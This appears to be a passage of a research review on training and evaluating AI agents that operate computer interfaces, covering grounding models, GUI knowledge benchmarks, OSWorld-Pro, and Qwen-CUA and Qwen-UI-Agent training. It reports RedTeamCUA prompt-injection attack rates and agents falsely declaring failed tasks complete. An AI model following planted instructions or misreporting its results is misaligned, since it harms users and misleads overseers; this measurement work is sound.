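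Because the planner stays the same, the swap shows that GPT-4o often chose the right target but failed to click it, and that Jedi, a fairly small model, could supply the missing skill. With the older grounding model Aguvis-72B, GPT-4o reached 17.0% in 15 steps, so about two thirds of the gain at that step limit came from having any trained grounding model rather than Jedi in particular.

The experiment is weaker evidence that general models needed interaction data. Jedi learned from labelled pictures, which don't record what happens after a click. A developer could add the same pictures to a general model's training without showing it any trajectories. However, some of the layout screenshots came from agents' runs in OSWorld and WindowsAgentArena, the two benchmarks that Xie and colleagues used to test Jedi. Jedi had not seen how to solve the tasks, but it may have found buttons more easily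 on these screens than it would in an unfamiliar program.

To teach Jedi to refuse impossible requests, Xie and colleagues made more than 2.6 million training examples by matching instructions with the wrong screenshots, yet Jedi-7B refused only four of the 54 such requests in OSWorld-G. UI-TARS-72B and Operator refused none. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model with a lower overall score, refused 21. A grounding model that always clicks somewhere will carry out a planner's mistaken instruction. GPT-4o and Jedi together still failed on 73% of OSWorld tasks at 100 steps.

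### What models know about interfaces

Finding a target can also require knowledge. For example, a model told to open a filter may need to know that a funnel icon means "filter". When Xie and colleagues reworded every OSWorld-G instruction to describe the target by features such as shape and position, scores generally rose, and Jedi-7B scored about the same as UI-TARS-72B, a model ten times its size. They conclude that small models already had enough pure grounding ability, and that the larger model's remaining advantage was background knowledge. Jedi-7B's results on ScreenSpot-Pro fit this conclusion, since it found 52.6% of the text targets but only 18.2% of the icons.

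Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI Knowledge Bench*, tried to measure this knowledge separately. Their benchmark has 3,483 questions about 292 applications on six platforms, and it covers three kinds of knowledge:

- Interface knowledge concerns what an element does, what the layout means, and what state the program is in, for example whether a button is disabled.
- Interaction knowledge concerns what an action does. The model sees a screenshot with a marked click and picks the screenshot that follows, or sees two screenshots and picks the action that came between them.
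- Procedure knowledge concerns the right order of steps, and whether a series of screenshots shows a finished task.

All the questions are multiple-choice or yes/no, and boxes or dots mark the relevant parts of the screen, so a model does not have to find anything or write a plan. The models all date from 2025. The table shows the share of correct answers for some of them.

| Model | Kind | Element's function | Program's state | Effect of an action | Task finished? | Order of steps | All questions |
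|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | General | 84.1% | 83.0% | 74.8% | 69.5% | 95.5% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General | 84.4% | 81.2% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 92.6% | 71.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General | 81.5% | 74.8% | 49.8% | 70.3% | 91.6% | 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | General | 67.8% | 53.2% | 51.7% | 16.2% | 48.9% | 45.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | GUI-trained | 59.5% | 49.5% | 22.2% | 38.7% | 55.3% | 44.3% |
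| GUI-Owl-7B | GUI-trained | 64.9% | 60.1% | 21.6% | 21.3% | 39.8% | 40.7% |

The strong general models nearly always identified the correct order of steps, but they were much less reliable at judging whether a task was finished. In one case, the task was to remove the Freeform app from the Mac's Dock, but the screenshots showed a different app disappearing. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all answered that the task was complete.

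Shi and colleagues hypothesize that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning improve how a model acts but add little knowledge of interfaces. Their main evidence is that UI-TARS-1.5-7B, built by giving Qwen2.5-VL-7B further GUI training, scores 0.9 points lower overall than the original model.

The details support the hypothesis less well. UI-TARS did better than the original on both kinds of procedure question, so its training apparently supplied some procedural knowledge. Its worst result was a 29-point fall on the effects of actions, and Shi and colleagues suspect that a model trained to carry out tasks had become worse at following quiz instructions. If so, the score partly measures how well the model follows those instructions. The "task finished?" column has the same problem. Its questions have three possible answers (yes, no and unknown), so guessing would give 33%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's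 16.2% can't be due to ignorance alone.

A more practical experiment gave UI-TARS-1.5-7B the knowledge as written plans. Without a plan, it completed 24.8% of OSWorld tasks. This rose to 27.6% with a plan from GPT-4o, 28.2% with a human plan, and 30.8% with a plan from o3. The GUI-trained model lacked some procedural knowledge that a general model had, though most of its failures must have had other causes. GPT-5.4 gained almost nothing from such help, presumably because it already knew the procedures.

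Shi and colleagues also turned 39 of their questions into small tasks, such as switching on a search restriction, and gave them to five general models. No model completed a task after getting the matching question wrong, so they conclude that the knowledge is necessary. But the models rarely completed a task after a right answer either. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best rate, at 20%, and two models completed no tasks. With so few successes, a handful of wrong answers would probably all have coincided with failed tasks by chance.

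### What an action changes

An agent that has clicked "Save" needs to see whether the file was saved. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) tests this ability with recordings of people doing office work on Linux. In 1,550 items, the model gets screenshots from just before and just after one action. It must identify the action (a click, drag, scroll, typed text or key command) and give details such as where the click landed or what the person typed. In another 463 items, it must put three screenshots from one recording in order, but in 105 of these, one screenshot is a decoy from a different recording, and the model is not told this. The decoys imitate a common problem in real work, where an old window or the wrong version of a file gets mixed up with the current one.

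Pillai and colleagues tested eight models, of which only Holo 3.1 is GUI-trained. Since 71% of the actions are clicks, they score each type of action separately, on a scale from 0 to 1 that counts both misses and false alarms, and average the five scores. Gemini 3.6 Flash came first with 0.80 and Claude Opus 4.8 second with 0.78. Holo 3.1 came seventh with 0.54, behind the open general models MiniMax M3 (0.63) and Kimi K2.6 (0.56). It scored 0.90 on clicks but gave the exact keys for only 2.7% of key commands, compared with 46.4% for Gemini. On the items with decoys, it found the decoy in 12.4% of cases and gave a fully correct answer in 5.7%, results that include the lowest of any model.

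Yet Pillai and colleagues list Holo 3.1 at 80.4% on OSWorld, above both MiniMax M3 and Kimi K2.6. A model can evidently complete most short desktop tasks without being good at reconstructing what happened between two screenshots. Perhaps it rarely needs that skill, because an agent has a record of the action it just took and only has to check the result. Short tasks also leave little time for old windows to accumulate.

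These results are not enough to conclude that GUI training harms this skill. Holo 3.1 is a small model that had to follow an unfamiliar answer format, and the benchmark does not include the general Qwen 3.5 model from which Holo 3.1 was trained. Kimi K2.6, a far larger general model, did only slightly better, though it ran with its reasoning turned off. The pattern agrees with GUI Knowledge Bench, where both GUI-trained models predicted the effects of actions poorly, but those models may have had the same trouble with the format.

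The general models were also unreliable. Opus 4.8 found 97.1% of the decoys in its best run but got the whole answer right in only 51.4% of cases. When it found the decoy, it therefore ordered the other two screenshots correctly about 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Gemini had the best result for ordering three screenshots without a decoy, at 65.1%. More reasoning made little difference. The screenshots can be minutes apart, so the model has to infer their order from the progress of the work, which is a largely different skill from recognising buttons.

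### Progress through a task

Tests on still images can't show which skill fails in the middle of a live task. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides each of 305 Linux tasks into smaller goals, 2,814 in all, which the agent has to reach in order. Human annotators spent more than 5,000 hours on recorded runs and produced 67,264 labels, marking which goal each step was aimed at, whether that goal was possible, and whether the step made progress or completed it. The team used these labels to choose an automatic judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, which then graded new runs by 14 models. The judge agrees with the annotators 94.1% of the time on whether a goal was completed, compared with 95.6% for a second human.

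An agent completes an OSWorld-Pro task if it reaches every goal that is possible. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 77.7%, which is 5.7 points below its 83.4% on OSWorld. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, which Wang and colleagues compare with the 83.4% that Opus 4.8 scored on OSWorld. MiniMax M3 fell from 75.2% on OSWorld to 28.9% on OSWorld-Pro. The new tasks use more programs and less common ones, so the drops reflect harder tasks as well as a different grading method.

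The 14 models, all of them general, differ greatly in how well they click. Among clicks aimed at a possible goal, the share that made progress was 92.5% for Opus 4.8, 89.0% for Opus 5 and 86.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 41.9% for Kimi K3 and 39.0% for MiniMax M3. A click can fail to make progress because it misses the button or because it hits the wrong one, so these figures reflect both grounding and planning. In MiniMax M3's runs, though, Wang and colleagues often saw plain misses, such as a click that landed beside the X when the model was trying to close a window. The old weakness persists in some general models, including very large ones such as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

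Clicking well is also not enough to complete tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B made progress with 82.7% of its clicks and GPT-5.6 Luna with 84.7%, yet Qwen completed 32.1% of the tasks and Luna 74.4%. The click rates may be similar partly because a model that gives up early never reaches the harder clicks. But a two-point difference in clicking is unlikely to explain a 42-point gap in completed tasks.

Dragging changed the most between versions, with 41.0% of drags and pointer movements making progress for Opus 4.7 and 74.3% for Opus 4.8. Wang and colleagues suspect that Anthropic trained the newer model specifically on pointer control. This is plausible, since a general improvement is unlikely to have been so uneven. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the judge is much less reliable about progress than about completion.

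The same records show wasted effort that a final score doesn't measure. In one run Opus 5 got stuck several times, and once took 59 steps that had nothing to do with its goal. Wang and colleagues don't report how common such episodes are. On average Opus 5 took 7.2 steps for each goal it completed, compared with 4.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 21.2 for MiniMax M3. Opus 5 abandoned impossible goals after an average of 9.5 steps, while Claude Sonnet 5 kept trying for 39.8.

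The team ran 79 of the tasks on other versions of Linux or other graphical interfaces instead of the usual Ubuntu desktop. Qwen 3.8 Flash Next, the best open model, completed 66.7% of the tasks built around rarely tested programs but 32.9% of the tasks on these unfamiliar desktops. MiniMax M3 fell from 40.2% to 10.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the unfamiliar desktops than on the rare programs, so the desktop tasks were probably not much harder. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers train mostly on the standard Ubuntu desktop and have little commercial reason to cover the others. If they are right, the open models' skill depends heavily on practice with that desktop, and their OSWorld scores, which come from the same desktop, overstate how capable they would be elsewhere.

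## General models compared with GUI-trained versions of themselves

Two groups at Alibaba have each published scores for a GUI-trained model and a closely related general model. The GUI-trained model scored 12.9 points higher on OSWorld-Verified in one comparison and 32.1 points higher on WebArena in the other. Only one group also tested general ability, and it found almost no loss. These comparisons are better evidence that GUI training raises scores than a leaderboard is, although the models in each pair also differed in other ways.

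### Why relatives make a better comparison

A gap between two unrelated models on a leaderboard reflects every difference between them. Comparing a general model with a version of itself trained further on interfaces removes most of these differences. Both versions have the same number of parameters and the same pre-training (the first stage of training, on huge amounts of text and images), so general ability can't easily explain a gap between them unless the added training changed it too.

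Qwen3-VL-8B was compared on a small scale with a version of itself trained in RiskWebWorld, but the test came from the same environment. The Alibaba groups trained their models on a much wider range of software and tested them on outside benchmarks.

The two pairs are not equally close. Qwen-UI-Agent was trained from the finished general model Qwen3.5-27B, so their scores allow a before-and-after comparison. Qwen-CUA and Qwen3.7 are more like siblings. The Qwen Team trained Qwen-CUA from a checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) of a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active for each token. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* gives the same size for Qwen 3.7 Plus, but the *Qwen-CUA* model card describes the released model's architecture as that of Qwen3.5, so the checkpoint may come from an older generation than Qwen3.7.

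### How the Qwen Team trained Qwen-CUA

Qwen-CUA observes the computer only through screenshots and acts only by mouse and keyboard. Its context holds up to 20 screenshots. When a task exceeds that limit, the harness replaces the ten oldest with a short placeholder but keeps the text of the model's reasoning and actions from those steps.

For practice, the team used nearly 100,000 virtual processors in Alibaba's cloud, enough to run tens of thousands of simulated computers at once. The software included mock websites as well as office, creative, scientific and engineering programs, which the team filled with realistic files. The team then wrote about 40,000 tasks. Each has an instruction, a starting state that the system can restore, and a program that checks the final state.

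Many of the tasks teach the model to operate a single application. Others leave out a necessary fact that the model can get only by asking a simulated user. The longest tasks involve several applications and are divided into phases. Once a checking program confirms that a phase is complete, the team can save that state and start the next phase from it. This lets the team test each phase separately and still train the model on the whole workflow.

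The team also recorded people working on desktops with their own files and history, and in specialist software such as the 3D program Blender. Trial and error alone teaches little in Blender, because a beginner clicking at random would almost never complete a useful task. The recordings show what people did but not why, so another model wrote a reason for each step, based on the earlier steps, the current screen and the person's action. The team then filtered out reasons that didn't fit. The remaining reasons may be sensible and still differ from the person's own.

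Qwen-CUA first learned to imitate such examples through supervised fine-tuning. The team then looked for training tasks that the model still failed and applications where it was weak. Teacher models produced new demonstrations of the failed tasks, and people recorded more of their own. The team then trained a new model on the improved collection, starting each round from the same checkpoint from mid-training, the stage between pre-training and fine-tuning. Improvements therefore carried over between rounds through the data rather than through the model's weights.

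Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model attempted each candidate task eight times. The team kept the tasks that the model solved at least once but not every time. If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, the task passes this filter with probability 1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8. That is about 99% for a task the model solves half the time, but only 34% for one it solves one time in twenty. The filter therefore removes many tasks that are hard but possible.

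During reinforcement learning, the model made up to 20 attempts at a task, each with a limit of 100 turns. The team discarded attempts that had broken down for technical reasons and kept the first 16 of the rest. The checking program gave each attempt i a reward r_i between 0 and 1. A formula then compared that reward with the others in the group:

A_i = (r_i − m) / (s + δ)

Here m is the group's mean reward, s is the standard deviation of its rewards, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The result, A_i, is the group-relative advantage, which measures how much better or worse the attempt went than the model's other attempts at the same task.

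Suppose three of the eight attempts in a group succeed with reward 1 and five fail with reward 0. The mean is 3/8 = 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484. Leaving out δ, each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ 1.29, and each failure has (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ −0.77. Training then makes the reasoning and actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. A group of 16 with six successes gives the same values. If only one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage rises to 2.65, so the model learns more from a rare success. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, which is why the team filtered such tasks out.

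The method is crude in one respect, because every word and action the model produced in an attempt gets the same advantage. A pointless detour in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the click that solved the task. The difference emerges only over many attempts, since detours also occur in failures. The team also weakened the update for any token (a word or part of one) whose probability had already changed a lot since the attempt. If the probability had doubled, the update shrank by about 21% after a success and 23% after a failure.

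### Qwen-CUA and Qwen3.7 on eight benchmarks

The scores below come from *Qwen-CUA*. RedTeamCUA plants hostile instructions in the web pages and messages that an agent reads. It measures how often the agent still completes the user's task and how often the attack succeeds.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.7 (general) | Qwen-CUA (GUI-trained) | GPT-5.5 (general) | Claude Opus 4.8 (general) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
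| OSWorld-Verified | 73.3% | 86.2% | 78.7% | 83.4% |
| OSWorld 2.0, binary completion | 2.5% | 18.5% | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial score | 22.5% | 48.4% | 47.5% | 54.8% |
| MyPCBench | 51.6% | 58.7% | 47.3% | 62.0% |
| MacAgentBench | 57.1% | 69.2% | 66.7% | 58.4% |
| Gym-Anything | 33.1% | 46.3% | 45.6% | 47.3% |
| ScienceBoard | 35.5% | 64.5% | 65.1% | 66.8% |
| WebArena | 46.2% | 64.2% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
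| RedTeamCUA, task success | 70.5% | 74.0% | 75.7% | 80.7% |
| RedTeamCUA, attack success | 36.6% | 16.4% | 15.6% | 0.7% |

Qwen-CUA did better than Qwen3.7 on all eight benchmarks. On OSWorld-Verified, it failed about half as often. On OSWorld 2.0, it completed about 20 of the 108 workflows, while Qwen3.7 completed about three. Qwen3.7 beat GPT-5.5 on one benchmark and Opus 4.8 on none, but Qwen-CUA beat GPT-5.5 on five and Opus 4.8 on two. Qwen-CUA thus roughly matched the leading general models of mid-2026, although the related Qwen3.7 was well behind them.

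The improvement extended well beyond ordinary office programs. The largest gain, 29 points, came on ScienceBoard, which uses research software. The gain on MacAgentBench was 12.1 points. The team describes its training computers as cloud machines and mentions Macs only for the test, so some of the skill seems to carry over to another operating system. Results varied greatly across the 97 applications in Gym-Anything. The score rose from 7.8% to 57.5% in the mathematics program GeoGebra but fell from 34.0% to zero in the email program BlueMail. Applications had an average of 13 tasks each, so a few unlucky attempts can change a score a lot.

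MyPCBench groups its tasks by what makes them hard, and its results suggest that GUI training helped more with long tasks than with tasks that require judgement. Qwen-CUA completed 63% of the long workflows, compared with 49% for Qwen3.7, 46% for Opus 4.8 and 27% for GPT-5.5. But it completed only 31% of the tasks where the agent had to notice that records contradicted each other, compared with 38% for Qwen3.7 and 69% for GPT-5.5. It also completed fewer of the tasks that involve looking up information than Qwen3.7 did (64% compared with 86%). The percentages fit groups of only 13 or 14 tasks, so Qwen-CUA probably completed just one task fewer than Qwen3.7 in the contradictory-records group and three fewer in the information group.

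Resistance to attack improved too, but Qwen-CUA still followed the planted instructions in about one case in six, compared with fewer than one in a hundred for Opus 4.8. This rate also depends on competence, because an agent that can't operate a program may also fail to carry out an attacker's instructions. On the chat program Rocket.Chat, Qwen-CUA had its lowest attack rate, 7.6%, but completed only 32.6% of the users' tasks.

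### What else differed between the two models

The comparison may understate what GUI training can do, because Qwen3.7 was already good at operating interfaces. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that in Qwen's own tests, Qwen3.7-Plus scored well above GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on ScreenSpot-Pro and the phone benchmark AndroidWorld. A general model is unlikely to reach that level without any GUI training, so the 12.9-point difference on OSWorld-Verified is best read as the effect of adding much more GUI training to the unknown amount Qwen3.7 had already received.

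Other differences probably made the gap look larger. On Gym-Anything, the Qwen Team ran Qwen-CUA with its thinking mode on and Qwen3.7 with it off, so the 13.2-point gain there reflects both GUI training and reasoning. The gain on WebArena is even less certain, because the two Alibaba reports give different scores for Qwen3.7.

The OSWorld 2.0 result is more reliable. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* lists almost the same scores for Qwen 3.7 Plus, with 2.8% binary completion and a 21.5% partial score. XLANG Lab helped develop both the benchmark and Qwen-CUA, and the team modelled its ask-the-user tasks on those in OSWorld 2.0. But only six of the benchmark's tasks require asking the user a question, so that resemblance can explain only a small part of the gain of about 17 tasks.

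The teacher models, which the team does not name, complicate the comparison further. If they were stronger general models than Qwen3.7, Qwen-CUA may have learned from their recorded demonstrations how to plan, check its work and handle exceptions, as well as how to use particular programs. Part of the gain would then come from the teachers' general ability.

The harness, the software around each model, also changed. The model card for *Qwen-CUA* describes the results as "system-level evaluations", which depend on the harness. For example, Qwen-CUA's long visual memory is a feature of its harness, although the team also trained the model to work with it. Data, computing power and harness all changed together, so the scores measure their combined effect.

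Longer reasoning does not explain Qwen-CUA's lead over Opus 4.8 on OSWorld-Verified. Qwen-CUA wrote about 3,600 tokens per task. Opus 4.8 scored 80.0% at a similar length and took about 21,800 tokens to reach 83.3%. A model that has practised similar tasks many times may have less to work out.

### How much reinforcement learning added

The final round of reinforcement learning added surprisingly little. On held-out tasks from several kinds of software, the fine-tuned model scored 0.734 before this stage and peaked at 0.770 after 800 updates, then fell to 0.762 over the last 200. The full run took about five days on 512 graphics processors. The peak gain of 3.6 points may be a slight overestimate, because the team used the same held-out tasks to choose the best of many checkpoints.

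Qwen-CUA must therefore have had most of its skill before that stage. The skill could have come from pre-training, mid-training, or the fine-tuning demonstrations. The team doesn't report how the mid-training checkpoint or Qwen3.7 performed on the held-out tasks, so each source's share is unknown. As a rough guide, if the 3.6 points carried over in full to OSWorld-Verified, they would account for a little over a quarter of Qwen-CUA's lead over Qwen3.7.

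The small final gain shows only that one more round of trial and error did little for a model that had already learned from a large collection of successful attempts. It does not show that practice matters little compared with imitation. Earlier rounds also included reinforcement learning, and if the resulting models served as teachers, the final model learned from their practice through its fine-tuning data. The teachers' demonstrations also came from models acting in software.

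The team also applied its recipe to a model with more than a trillion parameters, called Qwen-CUA-Max. The larger model scored 87.6% on OSWorld-Verified, just 1.4 points more than Qwen-CUA. On the long tasks in OSWorld 2.0, binary completion rose from 18.5% to 21.2% and the partial score from 48.4% to 53.3%, while the average output per task fell from about 245,000 tokens to 135,000. The extra size added about three completed workflows, far fewer than the 17 that separate Qwen-CUA from Qwen3.7. But the team gives no scores for the trillion-parameter model without GUI training, so it is unclear whether the recipe helps a very large model as much as a smaller one.

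### Qwen-UI-Agent and its base model

The MAI-UI Team instead trained separate experts for phones, desktops and the web, giving each some data from the other areas, and then merged their weights into one model. A vision-language model judged each step of the training attempts, so the team could keep the useful parts of failed ones. To protect general ability, the team added questions about mathematics, programming, images and tool use that the starting model could already answer, and used that model's own correct answers as training examples. According to the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, these questions preserved general ability much better than harder ones that the starting model got wrong.

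Reinforcement learning came in two stages. In the first, the model practised single actions that it often got wrong, such as choosing between similar icons or noticing that a repeated click has no effect. In the second, it attempted about 10,000 whole tasks, and checking programs gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The team used a group-relative advantage like Qwen-CUA's, but it occasionally retried tasks that were too hard instead of dropping them permanently, and moved them into full training once the model began to succeed.

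On WebArena, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen-UI-Agent scored 73.6%, compared with 41.5% for its base, Qwen3.5-27B. A second version, with 35 billion parameters and 3 billion active per token, scored 69.2%, compared with 40.8% for its base. These gains are probably overstated. The MAI-UI Team does not list the base scores among those it measured in its own setup, so the base models may have faced the uncorrected grading and had no command line. Qwen3.7's score differed by 12.8 points between the two Alibaba reports. If the team's setup would have raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by the same amount, about 19 points of the 32-point gain would remain.

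The comparison is cleaner on the clicking tests because the team ran both models itself. Scores rose from 68.4% for the base model to 76.6% for Qwen-UI-Agent on ScreenSpot-Pro, from 67.9% to 78.5% on the reworded OSWorld-G, and from 46.6% to 70.0% on UI-Vision, another test of finding targets. GUI training clearly improved grounding on these tests, even though the base model was already fairly good at it.

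The base model has no matching score on desktop tasks. Qwen-UI-Agent completed 13.9% of the OSWorld 2.0 workflows, compared with 2.8% for Qwen 3.7 Plus, a much larger general model. Part of the difference comes from the tools, because Qwen-UI-Agent could type commands and batch its actions, while Qwen 3.7 Plus took one action at a time.

The team also compared the model's behaviour before and after each stage of reinforcement learning. Practice on single actions raised the success rate on a test of repetitive loops from 72.9% to 82.4%. Practice on whole tasks made the model check its work more often. The share of attempts in which it changed something by command and then inspected the result on screen rose from 40.2% to 52.4%. The model also became less likely to declare success on OSWorld tasks it had failed.

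In one example, the model had to add a chart to a file. Before whole-task practice, it ran a script that counted the charts, found one, and stopped, although the chart was empty. After this practice, it reopened the file, found that a leftover copy of the program would overwrite the chart, closed that copy, and confirmed that the full chart appeared.

This is direct evidence that practice can teach a model to catch its own mistakes, which current agents rarely do. Fine-tuning on selected attempts had not been enough to teach this. But checking results is useful in many kinds of work, and a general model might learn to do it just as well by practicing programming.

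### Does GUI training cost general ability?

Training a general model on interfaces risks making it worse at other tasks. To check for this, the MAI-UI Team tested Qwen-UI-Agent and Qwen3.5-27B on 13 benchmarks, along with four narrower GUI-trained models (UI-Venus-1.5, GUI-Owl-1.5, EvoCUA-32B and OpenCUA-72B). The last column gives the best score among those four.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen3.5-27B (base) | Qwen-UI-Agent | Best narrower model |
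|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | University-level questions with images | 73.5 | 72.4 | 58.4 |
| RealWorldQA | Questions about photographs | 83.1 | 83.1 | 76.7 |
| CharXiv-RQ | Reasoning about charts | 76.8 | 77.7 | 58.1 |
| MathVision | Mathematics with figures | 82.0 | 82.8 | 60.8 |
| AI2D | Diagrams | 91.9 | 91.1 | 85.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 86.0 | 86.5 | 77.1 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 90.4 | 90.2 | 84.5 |
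| Tau2-Bench | Conversations that require tools | 89.2 | 89.9 | 48.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line work | 41.1 | 50.1 | 9.0 |
| Claw-Eval | Autonomous agent tasks | 66.9 | 73.5 | 46.3 |
| BFCL-v4 | Calling software functions | 71.3 | 74.2 | 48.8 |
| SkillsBench | Agent tasks | 24.9 | 28.0 | 3.3 |
| QwenClawBench | Agent tasks | 48.5 | 44.2 | 18.6 |

On the first seven benchmarks, which test general knowledge and reasoning, both models average 83.4, and no score changes by more than 1.1 points. On the six agent benchmarks, the average rises from 57.0 to 60.0. The largest gain is 9 points on Terminal-Bench, which makes sense because Qwen-UI-Agent's training included typed commands. QwenClawBench is the exception, dropping 4.3 points.

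GUI training does not have to reduce general ability, at least when the developer takes care to preserve it. The team gives no scores for a version trained without the general questions, so it is unclear whether training on interface data alone would reduce it.

The narrower models score far lower, especially on agent tasks outside the GUI. None completes more than 9% of the Terminal-Bench tasks. But the table can't show how much of that weakness GUI training caused, because these models did not start from Qwen3.5-27B and may have been less capable before GUI training.

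Xue and colleagues report that EvoCUA-32B scored lower after GUI training than its base model did on MMMU-Pro (59.2%, down from 68.1%) and on MMMU, an easier related benchmark (68.1%, down from 78.1%). The MAI-UI Team's rerun gave a similar 58.4% on MMMU-Pro, so the loss is probably real. The same training raised the model's score on OSWorld-Verified, which tests whole tasks, by about 15 points, but its score on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests finding small targets, fell from 57.1% to 49.8%.

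Xue and colleagues attribute EvoCUA's lower scores on general benchmarks to the general examples they mixed into its training. They had prepared those examples for another model, and the answers contained no extended reasoning, whereas EvoCUA's base model normally reasons at length. After training, the model's answers on general benchmarks shrank from an average of 3,620 tokens to 2,514. When the team trained OpenCUA-72B, which the examples suited, its MMMU score fell by only 1.5 points and its MMMU-Pro score rose by 3.5.

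This explanation agrees with the MAI-UI Team's finding that training on a model's own correct answers best preserves its abilities. It is not conclusive, because OpenCUA-72B had already been trained on GUI tasks and had less general ability to lose. Its MMMU-Pro score was 43.0% at the start. Xue and colleagues expected examples with extended reasoning to fix the problem but had not yet trained a model on them.

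Heavy GUI training may also make a model harder to teach later. *GUI-CIDER* (2026) describes a way to teach models more about interfaces during mid-training. As the amount of this material increased, the general model Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct completed more tasks, while OS-Atlas-Pro-7B, which had already had extensive GUI training, got steadily worse. *GUI-CIDER* attributes this decline to damage that the earlier training had done to the model's command of language, and recommends teaching interface knowledge before actions such as clicking. The two models differ in more than their GUI training, so the cause is uncertain. But the Qwen Team took a similar precaution with Qwen-CUA, starting every round of fine-tuning from the same mid-training checkpoint.

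## Experiments that vary the training data

In 2025, a training recipe built around recordings of people using software raised one general model's score on OSWorld-Verified from 5% to 45%. In 2026, the same recordings added less than one point to a newer general model's score, while practice in live software added about 27 points. The value of interaction data seems to depend on the kind of data and on what the model has already learned.

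### Recordings of people at work

*OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentNet, a collection of 22,625 tasks that people carried out on their own computers, using more than 140 applications and 190 websites. A tool recorded the screen, mouse and keyboard in the background. One task can produce thousands of raw signals, so software merged them into actions such as a click, a drag or a typed sentence. It then paired each click with the screen as it looked before the mouse started moving, because in a later image the pointer would already be on the button, and the model could learn to click wherever the pointer was.

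A model fine-tuned on 27,000 recordings of people using computers, without added reasoning, completed only 4.4% of OSWorld tasks. Wang and colleagues then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet compare the screens before and after each action, flag mistakes, and write out reasoning that could have led to each correct action. With this commentary and other changes to the training recipe, Qwen2-VL-7B reached 18.5% on the same number of recordings. When they changed only the commentary, the score rose from 11.5% with short reasoning to 15.3% with detailed reasoning about errors. Some of what the model learned therefore came from another general model rather than from the people in the recordings.

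Training on more recordings also helped, even when they came from other operating systems. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 9.8% on OSWorld, which uses Ubuntu, after training on 7,000 Ubuntu recordings, and 18.5% after training on 10,000 from Ubuntu and 17,000 from Windows and Macs. In separate runs, increasing the number of Ubuntu recordings from 3,000 to 10,000 raised the average score on three benchmarks by 72%, and increasing the number of Windows and Mac recordings from 3,000 to 14,000 raised it by 125%.

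The larger models gained the most. Qwen2.5-VL-32B rose from 3.9% to 34.8%, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B from 5.0% to 45.0%. These gains can't be attributed to human recordings alone, because the training data also included click targets, general text and images. The 72B model was also trained on 8,000 runs by o3 paired with Jedi.

More accurate clicking doesn't explain the gains either. The trained Qwen2-VL-7B found 45.7% of the targets in OSWorld-G, slightly fewer than the 46.5% found by the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Yet it completed 23.0% of OSWorld tasks in its best setting, about six times as many as the larger model. Part of that difference may come from the action format, as on RiskWebWorld.

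### The same recordings a year later

Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Video-as-Experience*, repeated the experiment with a newer model. They added video and sound processing to Qwen3.5-9B, then fine-tuned it on all of AgentNet. After fine-tuning, its OSWorld-Verified score rose from 42.7% to 43.5%, a gain of about three tasks. The original Qwen3.5-9B had scored 41.2%, close to the 45.0% of OpenCUA-72B, a model eight times its size that had trained on such recordings.

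Demonstrations by a stronger model did no better in another study. In *CUA-Gym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to imitate 3,578 successful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its score fell from 54.5% to about 53%.

The newer models may already have learned from similar data. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, annotated AgentNet's Ubuntu recordings. In *VideoAgentTrek*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025), working at Alibaba, extracted training data from tutorial videos before the company released Qwen3.5. Both companies therefore had such data, but this doesn't prove that they used it to train a general model.

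Alternatively, the training may have been too light. Sun and colleagues trained a small set of added weights and left the original ones fixed, whereas OpenCUA-72B's training used 266 billion tokens.

Imitation also leaves an agent unprepared for the screens its own mistakes lead to. *PRO-CUA* (2026) addresses this by letting the agent act first. A second model then grades possible next actions on the screens the agent reached, including those in failed runs. On three live-web benchmarks, agents trained this way did better than agents that imitated only successful runs.

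### Practice that a program can check

Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues point out in *Fara-1.5* that collecting human demonstrations is slow and expensive. A model can learn without demonstrations by practicing, but this requires tasks and programs that check whether the model completed them.

In CUA-Gym, one AI agent sets up two virtual machines, one in the starting state and one with the task already done. A second agent writes the checking program. This agent sees the instruction and both machines but not the first agent's scripts, so it has to check the result and can't repeat the steps that produced it. The two agents revise their work until the program can tell the machines apart. Language models then vote on the quality of the task, and a stronger agent attempts it to confirm that it is possible. This process produced 32,112 tasks in 16 desktop programs and 94 imitation web applications.

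Wang, Lu and colleagues used 10,858 of these tasks for reinforcement learning. This raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from about 53%, its score after imitation learning, to 62.1%, and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B from 62.2% to 72.6%. The smaller model thus nearly matched the score that a model with eleven times as many parameters had before reinforcement learning. It also learned to batch predictable actions, such as opening a menu and choosing an item, without being instructed to. This shortened its runs by 33 to 45%.

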